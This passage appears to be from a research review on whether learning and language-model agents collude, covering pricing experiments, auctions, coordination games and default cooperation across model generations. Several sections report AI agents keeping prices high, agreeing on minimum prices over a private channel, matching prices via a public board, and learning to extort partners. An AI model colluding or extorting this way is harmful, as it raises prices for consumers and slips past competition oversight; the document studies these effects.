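Some researchers object that learning sellers may charge high prices because they have learned badly. A seller that stops experimenting too soon may never discover that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues themselves raise this objection to Waltman and Kaymak's (2008) earlier experiment with Q-learning sellers. In that experiment, the sellers held back output even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so they could not have been deterring each other.

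Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) offers a more specific explanation, called spontaneous coupling. Two sellers that learn from the same sequence of rounds can come to favour high prices together, although neither reacts to the other. The earlier prisoner's dilemma can show how this happens if a high price counts as cooperation and a low price as defection. The sellers earn 3 each if both prices are high and 1 each if both are low. If the prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each seller ignores its rival's price and keeps one estimate of what each of its own prices earns. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it charged halfway towards what it earned.

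Suppose some early experiments have left both sellers with an estimate of 3 for the low price and 2.2 for the high price.

1. Both charge the low price, because it has the higher estimate. Each earns 1, and the estimate for the low price falls from 3 to 2.
2. The high price, at 2.2, now looks better to both sellers, so they switch in the same round.
3. Each earns 3, and the estimate for the high price rises to 2.6, then 2.8, and eventually almost to 3.
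4. The estimate for the low price stays at 2, because neither seller charges it any more. It would actually earn 5, but neither seller finds this out.

The sellers switch together because both have earned the same disappointing amounts at the low price. If one had switched alone, it would have earned 0, halved its estimate for the high price to 1.1, and gone straight back to the low price. They end up at the high price without any threat, and neither would punish the other for leaving it.

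In the same example, the coupling can end if either seller tries the low price once. That seller earns 5, raises its estimate for that price to 3.5, and begins to undercut. Arslan and colleagues note that spontaneous coupling disappears when sellers experiment often. It also doesn't occur with one kind of learner studied by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, which after each round updates its estimates for all prices, including those it didn't charge. Such a seller would learn immediately that the low price could have earned 5.

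Calvano and colleagues' first experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. If coupling caused the high prices, their sellers without memory should have reached them too, but those sellers priced almost competitively. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later paper that responds directly to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the sellers experiment. They maintain that sellers that experiment at random learn genuinely collusive strategies, even if they update only their estimate for the price they charged.

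The experiment by Arslan and colleagues shows that high prices can also arise without punishment. In some of their markets, sellers couldn't see each other's prices, so they couldn't respond to a price cut. Sellers that always met the same rival still settled on higher prices than sellers whose rivals changed. Most of these prices were not stable in the game-theoretic sense, because a seller could have gained by cutting its price. The researchers then used predictions written in advance to test whether spontaneous coupling was the explanation. About half of the predictions were in the right direction, but only one result was clear enough to rule out chance, so the cause remains uncertain.

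These results are compatible with those of Calvano and colleagues, whose sellers had hundreds of thousands of periods to discover that undercutting is profitable. Arslan and colleagues ran each market for only 8,000 rounds, and experimentation faded quickly. Both mechanisms are probably real, and the learning conditions determine which one operates. A test for collusion that looks for punishment would miss coupled sellers. Checking whether a seller could profit by cutting its price would catch most of them, but would miss sellers that successfully deter each other from undercutting.

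### Language-model sellers

A language model can set prices without first practising for 850,000 periods. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents play the same pricing game for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and wrote notes that it could read in the next period. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or punishment, or reveal that the rival was also a program.

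The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In both, they asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies. In the first, they also told it to avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged risky experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but agents given the first came close to monopoly profits, while those given the second earned an average profit of 28.6, an index of about 0.55.

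The agents learned nothing new from the second version. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether undercutting usually increases sales, agents with either version answered yes in all 20 trials. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. In their notes, agents with the second version wrote more about undercutting and exploring, while agents with the first wrote more about keeping prices where they were.

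Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' notes affected prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. On average, the agent charged 0.039 more than it had originally. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, it charged 0.038 less. Each change is about 5% of a monopolist's markup, so the notes influence the agent's decisions, but these single sentences account for only a small part of the high prices.

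There is less evidence that the agents punished each other. When one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other then cut its own by about 0.01 with the first version of the instructions and about 0.002 with the second. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with reward and punishment. But a seller that looked only one period ahead would have responded about four times as strongly as the agents with the first version did. The pattern could just as well come from agents adjusting their prices slowly, and Fish and colleagues did not force a price cut to test which explanation was right.

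Fish and colleagues also added an instruction to prefer profit received sooner to profit received later. The theory of repeated games predicts that this should make collusion harder, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. The instruction may have been too vague to make the agents impatient, because it didn't say how much less later profit was worth. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future made the agents think about it more.

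The tendency has persisted through two years of progress in language models. When the researchers tested GPT-5.2 agents in February 2026 with the first version of the instructions, the agents charged 1.79 on average, less than most of the GPT-4 agents had charged with the same instructions but still well above 1.47.

Wording may also have mattered in an experiment by Huang and colleagues, although their evidence is much thinner. Three sellers with a unit cost of 10 played the simple Bertrand game for ten rounds, and the cheapest made the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or if the winning price stayed at 15 or more. One of five runs was collusive with basic instructions, none of five when the instructions also advised the sellers to value long-term returns, and three of five when the instructions also gave them a patient, long-term personality. If the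 three collusive runs in the last two groups were distributed at random, all three would fall in the final group one time in twelve. The sellers could also broadcast messages in every round, so even the collusive runs don't show that sellers can coordinate through prices alone.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents had identical wholesale costs and each was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and, like an ordinary cartel, had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

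The second result suggests that a public price list can partly replace private conversation. But sellers in the simple Bertrand game also end up with identical prices when they compete fully, because they all charge their cost. Matching prices are evidence of collusion only if they are well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't publish the prices, profits or number of runs. Similar agents might also arrive at the same price independently. In another experiment in the same post, 18 of 30 agents that started work together chose the same name for their branch of a software project.

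### How the auction format matters

Bidders in an auction collude by bidding low. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose two bidders both value an item at 1. If both bid 0.2, each wins half the time and earns 0.4 on average. If one raises its bid to 0.21 while the other stays at 0.2, it wins every time and earns 0.79, so low bids are as hard to sustain as high prices. In the one-round equilibrium, both bid 1 and earn nothing.

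In a second-price auction, the winner pays the other bidder's bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so bidding its full value is at least as good as any other bid, and a learner doesn't have to guess what its rival will do next. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the best bid is just above the rival's. If one learner starts bidding less, the other can profit by bidding less too.

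*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) found that Q-learning bidders settled on bids well below the item's value in first-price auctions, but learned to bid close to its value in second-price auctions. A designer can therefore influence how much bidders collude just by choosing the auction format.

Fish and colleagues also saw low bids when language models bid in first-price auctions, but only with some instructions. Bidders told that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, far below the 50% each that two bidders would have earned by colluding perfectly. Bidders told instead that higher bids win more often earned only 0.6%. The study had 12 runs with each set of instructions and no second-price auctions for comparison.

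Competition authorities often recommend sealed bids to prevent collusion among human bidders. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) explain in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that open auctions with rising bids are vulnerable to cartels, because members can signal to each other and punish a defector on the spot. Sealed bids let a cartel member defect without immediate detection, which protects the auctioneer against bidders that rely on punishment. They may do little against learners whose bids fall together without any threat, and Banchio and Skrzypacz found the low bids in a sealed first-price auction.

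### More sellers, and more varied ones

Collusion should become harder as sellers are added, because a seller that undercuts can take customers from more rivals. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Part of this decline may come from worse learning. Each seller must track more prices, so its table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. When the researchers gave three sellers more time to experiment, the index rose to nearly 0.75.

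Calvano and colleagues cite older laboratory experiments with people in which tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four or more. Some later experiments found more collusion. Learning programs may therefore keep prices high in markets that would be competitive with human sellers. Anthropic's test included up to eight sellers, but without profit figures we can't tell whether collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew.

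Differences between sellers had less effect than economists usually expect. When Calvano and colleagues cut one seller's unit cost from 1 to 0.5, the index fell only from 0.85 to 0.76, and at a cost of 0.25 it was still 0.71. The sellers settled on prices that gave the less efficient one a disproportionate share of the gains, which lowered their total profit. Collusion weakened more when a seller entered and left the market at random. The index then fell below 0.60, punishments became mild, and a price cut was often profitable.

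Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the first version of their instructions with one that had the second. Both charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the second version charged less and earned more than its rival, and the agent with the first version charged less than it would have against a rival with the same instructions. A firm whose agent is reluctant to undercut would therefore earn less than its rival, which gives the firm a reason to change the instructions. If enough firms did so, prices would fall, though these runs suggest they might stay above the competitive level.

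In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo and colleagues also vary how patient the agents are and what data they have. Both matter in the theory of repeated games, which assumes patient players that can see each other's moves. In the market described above, a seller with *d* = 0.3 gains by undercutting the monopoly price even if its rival is perfectly patient and will punish it forever, so one impatient seller can be enough to end the collusion.

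### Evidence from petrol stations

Researchers studying a real market can't know every seller's costs or rerun the market with one thing changed, as they can in a simulation, and firms rarely reveal what pricing software they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices.

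Stations that appeared to adopt the software increased their profit margins only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations, since better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

The study doesn't show how this happened. The stations may have learned to punish price cuts, their programs' estimates may have risen together, or the software may just have reacted faster. Brown and MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that fast, reactive pricing can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, because a firm gains little from a price cut that its rival will match within minutes. The study also doesn't establish that the software used reinforcement learning, and it doesn't cover language models,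 which came into commercial use for pricing later.

Telling these explanations apart requires examining the programs. Calvano and colleagues point out that a competition authority could demand a firm's pricing software and run it in a simulated copy of the market, which it can't do with a human manager. The authority could then force a price cut and watch how the rival's program responds.

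## How do the partners met in training shape cooperation?

Petrol stations compete with the same neighbours every day, but the operator of an online platform can decide which sellers face each other and may give a seller a new rival every time. How sellers are matched affects whether a seller will ever face retaliation for a price cut. It also affects what a learning agent can learn, because training only prepares it for the kinds of partner it meets.

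### Keeping a partner or changing it

In September 2026, Arslan and colleagues tested how prices change when learning sellers keep the same rival. They registered their main hypothesis and analysis before the experiment. Each run had four sellers, A, B, C and D, and sixteen two-seller markets in parallel. In half the runs, A always faced B and C always faced D. In the other half, the researchers re-paired the four at random about every 50 rounds. They also varied whether sellers could see their rival's prices and whether they could send short messages. A later check found that the messages were nearly identical whatever the market was doing. A Q-learning table chose the prices, and the small language model attached to it had almost no influence.

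Keeping the same partner raised the profit index by 0.27 on average over the course of training, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.35. In all twenty matched comparisons, the index was higher when the partner stayed the same. The effect also appeared in all 25 repeats of the experiment that used a plain Q-learning table instead of a language model.

The effect was more durable when sellers couldn't see their rival's prices. Averaged over training, the index was 0.53 for sellers that kept the same rival and 0.23 for those that didn't, and the gap had grown to 0.52 by the end of training. When prices were visible, the final gap was 0.15, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.46, and changing rivals mostly slowed the rise to high prices. After a million rounds, plain Q-learning sellers that could see prices had an index of 0.89 with the same rival and 0.67 with changing rivals. When prices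 were hidden, the figures were 0.68 and −0.09. The researchers had not planned this split between visible and hidden prices in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) study whether players can cooperate when they meet at random and can't recognise each other. A victim of defection can't track down the defector, but can start defecting against everyone they meet. Their new partners do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the player who started it. The fear of setting this off can keep everyone cooperating.

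Such a punishment arrives late, so it deters less than retaliation by a lasting partner. If four players are paired at random each round, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a player who defects earns 5 at once. In the next round, it has a one-in-three chance of meeting its victim again. Otherwise it meets a player who is still cooperating and earns another 5, and everyone defects only after that. At *d* = 0.6, defecting is worth 8.5 and cooperating 7.5. With a lasting partner who plays grim trigger, defecting would be worth only 6.5. Cooperation among the four requires *d* to be at least about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a lasting pair, and players in a larger population would need to be even more patient. Ellison showed that this kind of cooperation can survive a few mistakes.

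The theory fits the direction of the result, but it can't explain the hidden-price markets because, as Arslan and colleagues point out, community enforcement requires players to notice a defection. Spontaneous coupling, described earlier, might explain those markets.

Further runs suggest that the number of rivals matters more than the length of each relationship. With only two sellers in the population, re-pairing always returned the same rival, and the effect disappeared. In another version, caused by a programming error, each seller had about three permanent partners in different markets. The index was only 0.05 higher than with full re-pairing (interval −0.07 to 0.17), compared with 0.23 higher for one permanent partner. There were only five repeats, and the interval is too wide to show that three permanent partners raise the index no more than constant re-pairing. The pattern fits coupling,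 but it also fits the simpler explanation that a seller with several rivals adapts to their average behaviour, which is more competitive.

The researchers also let language models set the prices themselves, without training them for the task. The table shows the average profit index over the last 100 of 500 rounds for prompts that left out the rival's price.

| Model | Same partner throughout | New pairs every round |
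|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Only the Qwen models responded to keeping a partner. The Mistral sellers already earned nearly monopoly profits, so keeping a partner could hardly have helped them. Part of the gap between Qwen models that kept a partner and those that were re-paired arose because a re-paired model's record of past rounds mixed several rivals together. When the researchers showed it only rounds with its current rival, its index rose from 0.04 to 0.25. The models could also have worked out the rival's price from their own sales, so these runs don't rule out punishment. When the prompt included the rival's price, the 7B Qwen model showed a gap of 0.22 in ten runs and 0.01 in the next ten. All the models were small ones from 2024, and all used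 one prompt.

Arslan and colleagues show that a platform could affect prices by re-pairing sellers, without changing the sellers' software, at least in this simulated market. They don't claim that their results apply to commercial pricing tools or to markets with more than two firms, or that re-pairing would be an effective or cheap remedy for high prices.

### Conventions that fail with strangers

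After training, the researchers also took sellers that had always faced the same rival and paired them with sellers they had not trained with, a test called cross-play. The index fell by 0.33 when prices were visible but only 0.02 when they were hidden. Calvano and colleagues' sellers, described earlier, lost even more in cross-play. But sellers have opposing interests, so a fall in profits could mean either that they failed to understand each other or that they began to compete.

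The card game Hanabi removes this ambiguity because all players share one score. Each player sees everyone's cards except its own. The team must play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to tell another player which of its cards have a certain colour or number. A hint can also have a private meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", which helps only a partner that knows the code.

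Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much self-play agents depend on such codes. The agents scored 23.97 on average with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents from separate training runs of the same method. In one pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, and the partner took this as an instruction to play its second. The agents misunderstood each other because they had learned different conventions, although both were highly skilled and neither was selfish.

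A simpler game shows why self-play leads to this. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. Nine of the levers pay 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth pays 0.9. The nine are unlabeled, so players can't indicate which one they prefer. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point, but two agents trained separately in this way match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do much better by both choosing the 0.9 lever, which is a focal point because it is the only one a stranger can identify from the payoffs, but self-play would never select it.

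Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called other-play. Swapping the names of the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game, so during training they gave each player its own random relabelling of the colours. A code such as "blue means play your leftmost card" then stops working, because what one player calls blue may be red to the other. The average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while the score with familiar partners stayed at about 24. Adding a second task, in which agents predicted whether a card was playable, raised cross-play to 22.07.

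Other-play can only remove conventions that depend on symmetries the designer has identified. Some agents developed private codes that still worked after relabelling, such as using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents trained the same way from a different random start. Success with similarly trained agents is therefore a poor guide to success with people, who bring conventions from outside the training pool.

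### Training with a varied pool

A designer can also expose an agent to many arbitrary conventions instead of removing them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put tomatoes in pots, wait for the soup, fetch dishes and deliver the meals. Both receive the same reward for each delivery, but they can still coordinate badly, for example by blocking a narrow passage or by each expecting the other to fetch the dishes.

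Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages. In the first, 32 agents train separately in self-play, so they develop different habits. The researchers save a copy of each agent at the start of training, when it acts more or less at random, again when it earns half its eventual reward, and at the end. In the second stage, a new agent trains with all 96 saved copies as partners. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

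Including unskilled partners in training made the biggest difference. When paired with a program that imitated human players, agents trained with the full pool of partners made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 for agents trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Agents trained only with experts apparently don't learn what to do when a partner stands still or takes the wrong dish. Once the pool included less skilled versions of the partners, also varying the size and memory of the partners' neural networks brought no further improvement.

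Training with many partners doesn't guarantee variety. Strouse and colleagues also trained 32 agents together in random pairs, and these agents worked less well with partners they hadn't trained with. When all the agents learn from each other for a shared reward, they tend to settle on the same way of playing, so each one trains with partners that have much the same habits. Hu and colleagues found something similar in Hanabi, where training a population of agents did not produce high cross-play scores.

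In a study with 114 people, teams that included a fictitious co-play agent made more deliveries than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner. It moved around more, which suggests fewer collisions, and it used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

The partners in the pool still have to differ in their aims, not only in their habits and levels of skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where onion soup is the more efficient choice. Every agent that trains for the reward learns to cook onions, so the pool contains partners that make onion soup in different ways but none that prefers tomatoes. When a person started a tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent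 spoiled it, because its training had not prepared it for a partner with a different aim.

Designers can also look for different conventions deliberately instead of relying on chance, as *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) does in Overcooked. But training partners can be very different from each other and still teach an agent little that is useful with people. In that paper, an agent trained on conventions chosen only because they worked badly with each other did not beat the average score people achieve with an expert human partner. The method's full version did, by a margin that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

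### Strangers with interests of their own

In Hanabi and Overcooked, a stranger may be confusing but has no reason to exploit its partner. In a social dilemma, a stranger does have a reason, so an agent that cooperates with every stranger may do badly. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, covers both kinds of game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes its 21 worlds, which include versions of Commons Harvest and Cleanup.

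Melting Pot tests agents in a game they have trained in, but with partners they haven't met. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train in the game for as long as their designers like. The researchers separately train a background population to have particular habits. In Cleanup, for example, one kind of background agent cleans only if others are cleaning. The focal agents can't train further once they meet the background agents in the test. The main score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

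The proportion of focal agents in the group also varies between tests. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car maker, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test shows whether their way of cooperating survives a few newcomers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the habits of others. A universalisation test uses only copies of a single focal agent, which exposes groups that rely on a fixed division of labour. If a Cleanup group depends on two agents that always clean, copies of one of the others wouldn't clean and would have no apples to eat.

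The researchers compared "selfish" agents, which each received their own reward, with "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards during training. On average, the prosocial agents scored lower in the tests, even though they had learned to act for the good of the group. In the worlds based on the stag hunt and on a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well in training as the selfish agents, but with unfamiliar partners their scores were closer to those of an agent that acted at random.

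Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the prosocial agents having trained only with cooperative partners, so that they never had to learn how to respond to a defector. In the stag hunt described earlier, an agent that always hunts the stag earns 1 each time if its partners do too. If half of its partners hunt hares, it averages −0.1, which is less than it would earn by hunting hares.

Background agents usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents, but the main score ignores that benefit, so the prosocial agents' lower scores don't mean they were worse partners. Part of the difference may also come from poor learning, because an agent that receives the group's reward can't easily tell which of its own actions helped. Cleanup was an exception to the general pattern. Only prosocial agents did significantly better than random there, because the selfish ones never learned to clean.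 Shared rewards can therefore help agents learn to cooperate but still leave them unable to protect that cooperation.

Varying the preferences within a training population might reduce this weakness. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a social value orientation, a term from psychology for how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. In two social dilemmas, agents from populations with mixed orientations learned policies that earned more and worked in a wider range of situations than those of agents from populations with a single orientation. An agent in a mixed population has to deal with both generous and selfish partners, which the prosocial agents in Melting Pot didn't. But the researchers built these preferences into the agents' rewards, so some agents may already have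 cared about others, and the result doesn't show that diversity makes purely selfish agents cooperate.

The board game Diplomacy adds alliances that can change. Seven players compete for territory, and a player can use its units to support another player's attack. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) used more than 150,000 games between people to train an agent for a version without a communication channel. In that version, players can find allies only by watching each other's moves.

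Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, by self-play without any human games. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), DORA was better than people at a two-player version but played poorly in the seven-player game with agents other than itself. In the two-player version, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an agent doesn't need its opponent to share its conventions. With seven players, it needs allies who can recognise its offers of support.

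The starting point of self-play affects which conventions emerge. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained agents that began from a model of human play. These agents did better against human-like players if the researchers stopped self-play early, or if the model of human play supplied the moves to consider throughout training. Further self-play can therefore make an agent worse in a group of human-like players even as it improves among agents like itself. Likewise, an earlier self-play agent from 2019 did better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people.

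### Cooperation through inference about the partner

Varied partners can also lead selfish agents to cooperate in a social dilemma, without any change to their rewards. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. In each round, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

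Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player. A fixed player is defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one such player, but the researchers drew the probabilities at random, so most fixed players behaved in a less orderly way. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of player they faced. They could do this because their neural networks took in the whole history of the current game.

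The learning agents came to cooperate with each other after training in a pool that also included fixed players. When the researchers removed the fixed players, the learners ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the fixed players stayed but each agent knew from the start of a game whom it was facing. Cooperation therefore required both a mix of partners and a need to find out about the partner during play.

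To explain the result, Weis and colleagues broke the process into stages, first training an agent only against players with fixed strategies. The agent learned to identify its opponent in the early rounds and then switch to the strategy that earned the most against it, such as defecting against a player that always cooperates. This adjustment, called in-context learning, happens within a single game without changing the agent's network.

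An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion. The researchers froze the trained agent and let a new one learn against it. The new agent learned to make cooperation its partner's best option while taking most of the gains. Suppose an extorter cooperates 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. A partner that always cooperates earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 per round, compared with 0 if it always defects, while the extorter gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A partner that only looks for its best reply will therefore cooperate, even though the extorter earns twice as much.

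The researchers then trained two extorters against each other. If both strictly followed the rule in the example, they would soon defect permanently, because neither would cooperate again after the other had defected. But each can do better by cooperating, since full cooperation earns 0.6 against this rule and defection earns nothing. Each agent's attempt to extort therefore gives the other a reason to cooperate more. In the experiment, both became more cooperative during a game, and training then reinforced this change from one game to the next.

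A mixed pool combines these pressures because an agent trains against both fixed players and other learners. The fixed players force it to keep adapting to whoever it meets, which leaves it open to pressure from the other learners. If it knows from the start that its opponent is a learner, it no longer has to adapt to find out, and the opponent loses this way of influencing it. Without fixed players, agents don't learn to adapt at all. In an early phase of mixed training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later on.

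This explanation is better supported than most in this field, because the researchers tested each stage separately and ran the main experiment with two learning methods. In the first, the network shifts directly towards actions that have been rewarded. In the second, it learns to predict how a game will continue and compares its options by simulating future rounds. The last stage was less reliable with the first method, because some pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation but later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random start of training.

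In the comparison without fixed players, agents using the prediction method lost a useful introduction to the game as well as the varied opponents. They normally began by studying 200,000 games between fixed players, but here the researchers replaced those games with random moves. The lost introduction is unlikely to explain the result, because agents using the other learning method never had one and still ended up defecting.

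The experiments cover one game with two players and two moves, and the cooperating learners had trained together, so it is less clear how far the finding extends. Pairing learners from separate training runs (cross-play) would show whether they can cooperate with unfamiliar partners or only with those they trained with. If the mechanism carries over to markets, sellers could also learn to collude, cooperating with each other to keep prices high.

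The trained agents were small networks with no language ability, although VentureBeat, a technology news site, described them as language models. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told the site that developers could get similar results by training language-model agents with partners that differ in their prompts, training or strategies, but the published experiments don't test this.

Arslan and colleagues tested a related prediction. If language models can infer what kind of partner they face, they may not need a lasting partner to reach high prices, so the researchers expected a gap of less than 0.10 between sellers that kept their rival and those that changed rivals. The gap was 0.075 when re-paired sellers stayed together for 20 rounds at a time, 0.22 in the first ten runs with a new rival every round, and 0.38 with the rival's price hidden. However, these models had never trained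 against a mixed pool, so the test provides little evidence about agents that have.

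## Do language models cooperate by default, and does greater capability change that?

Language models have tendencies even in games they were never trained on, so researchers can study how they behave by default, when nobody tells them to cooperate. Their default behavior differs by developer and has changed from one model generation to the next. Results from 2023 and 2024 are now out of date, although researchers still use many of the same games.

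### Two players

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round, two-player games against each other and against simple scripted players. The prompts gave only the payoffs and the moves so far, and labelled the options F and J to avoid hinting at what they meant. In the prisoner's dilemma, one scripted player defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with that player again after the first round, as in the strategy called grim trigger.

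Defecting may have been the right choice, because it earns the most against a player that will cooperate whatever happens. When told exactly what the scripted player would do, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. It began cooperating again in round 3 when told instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

GPT-4 did worse in a game where players score only if they choose the same option but each prefers a different one, as in Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle. People who play such games repeatedly often take turns getting their preferred option. GPT-4 failed to do this with a scripted player that alternated, though it improved when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that, among later models, Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of a repeated version, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

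*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison of newer models, covering 25 from seven developers. Its prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs described earlier and lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. They played against copies of themselves, other models and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The models performed similarly in games of pure coordination or competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

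Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's.

| Model line | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

Affonso's figure of a 33-fold decline in cooperation at OpenAI compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Between models of the same line, the decline is eightfold or tenfold. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline doesn't extend to all of OpenAI's newer models. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated close to 70% of the time, and its two small Haiku models near 40%. Larger models from the same developer tended to cooperate more, but the developer was a better predictor of cooperation than a model's size, its generation or whether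 it was a reasoning model.

These rates are averages over a pool that includes players who always defect, so even a model that followed tit-for-tat would score well below 100%. The final round is better evidence of why a model cooperates, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, like the selfish player in Fudenberg and Maskin's discussion, who cooperates only while there is future cooperation to protect. Claude may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but Affonso acknowledges that the model may simply fail to reason backwards from the last round.

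de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a similar split in 20-round games against scripted partners. Some newer models kept cooperating to the end, and others consistently defected in the last round. The researchers also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the best choice for each player whatever the other does. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time, while models from the previous generation did so less consistently. Some of the defection in older experiments may therefore have come from misunderstanding the game.

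### Shared resources

Misunderstanding was certainly part of the problem in GovSim, a simulation of groups that share a resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five copies of a model a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but fishing ends for good if fewer than 5 tons are left. If each agent catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, but if each catches 15, the remaining 25 grow back to only 50, which is too little to supply the same catch again.

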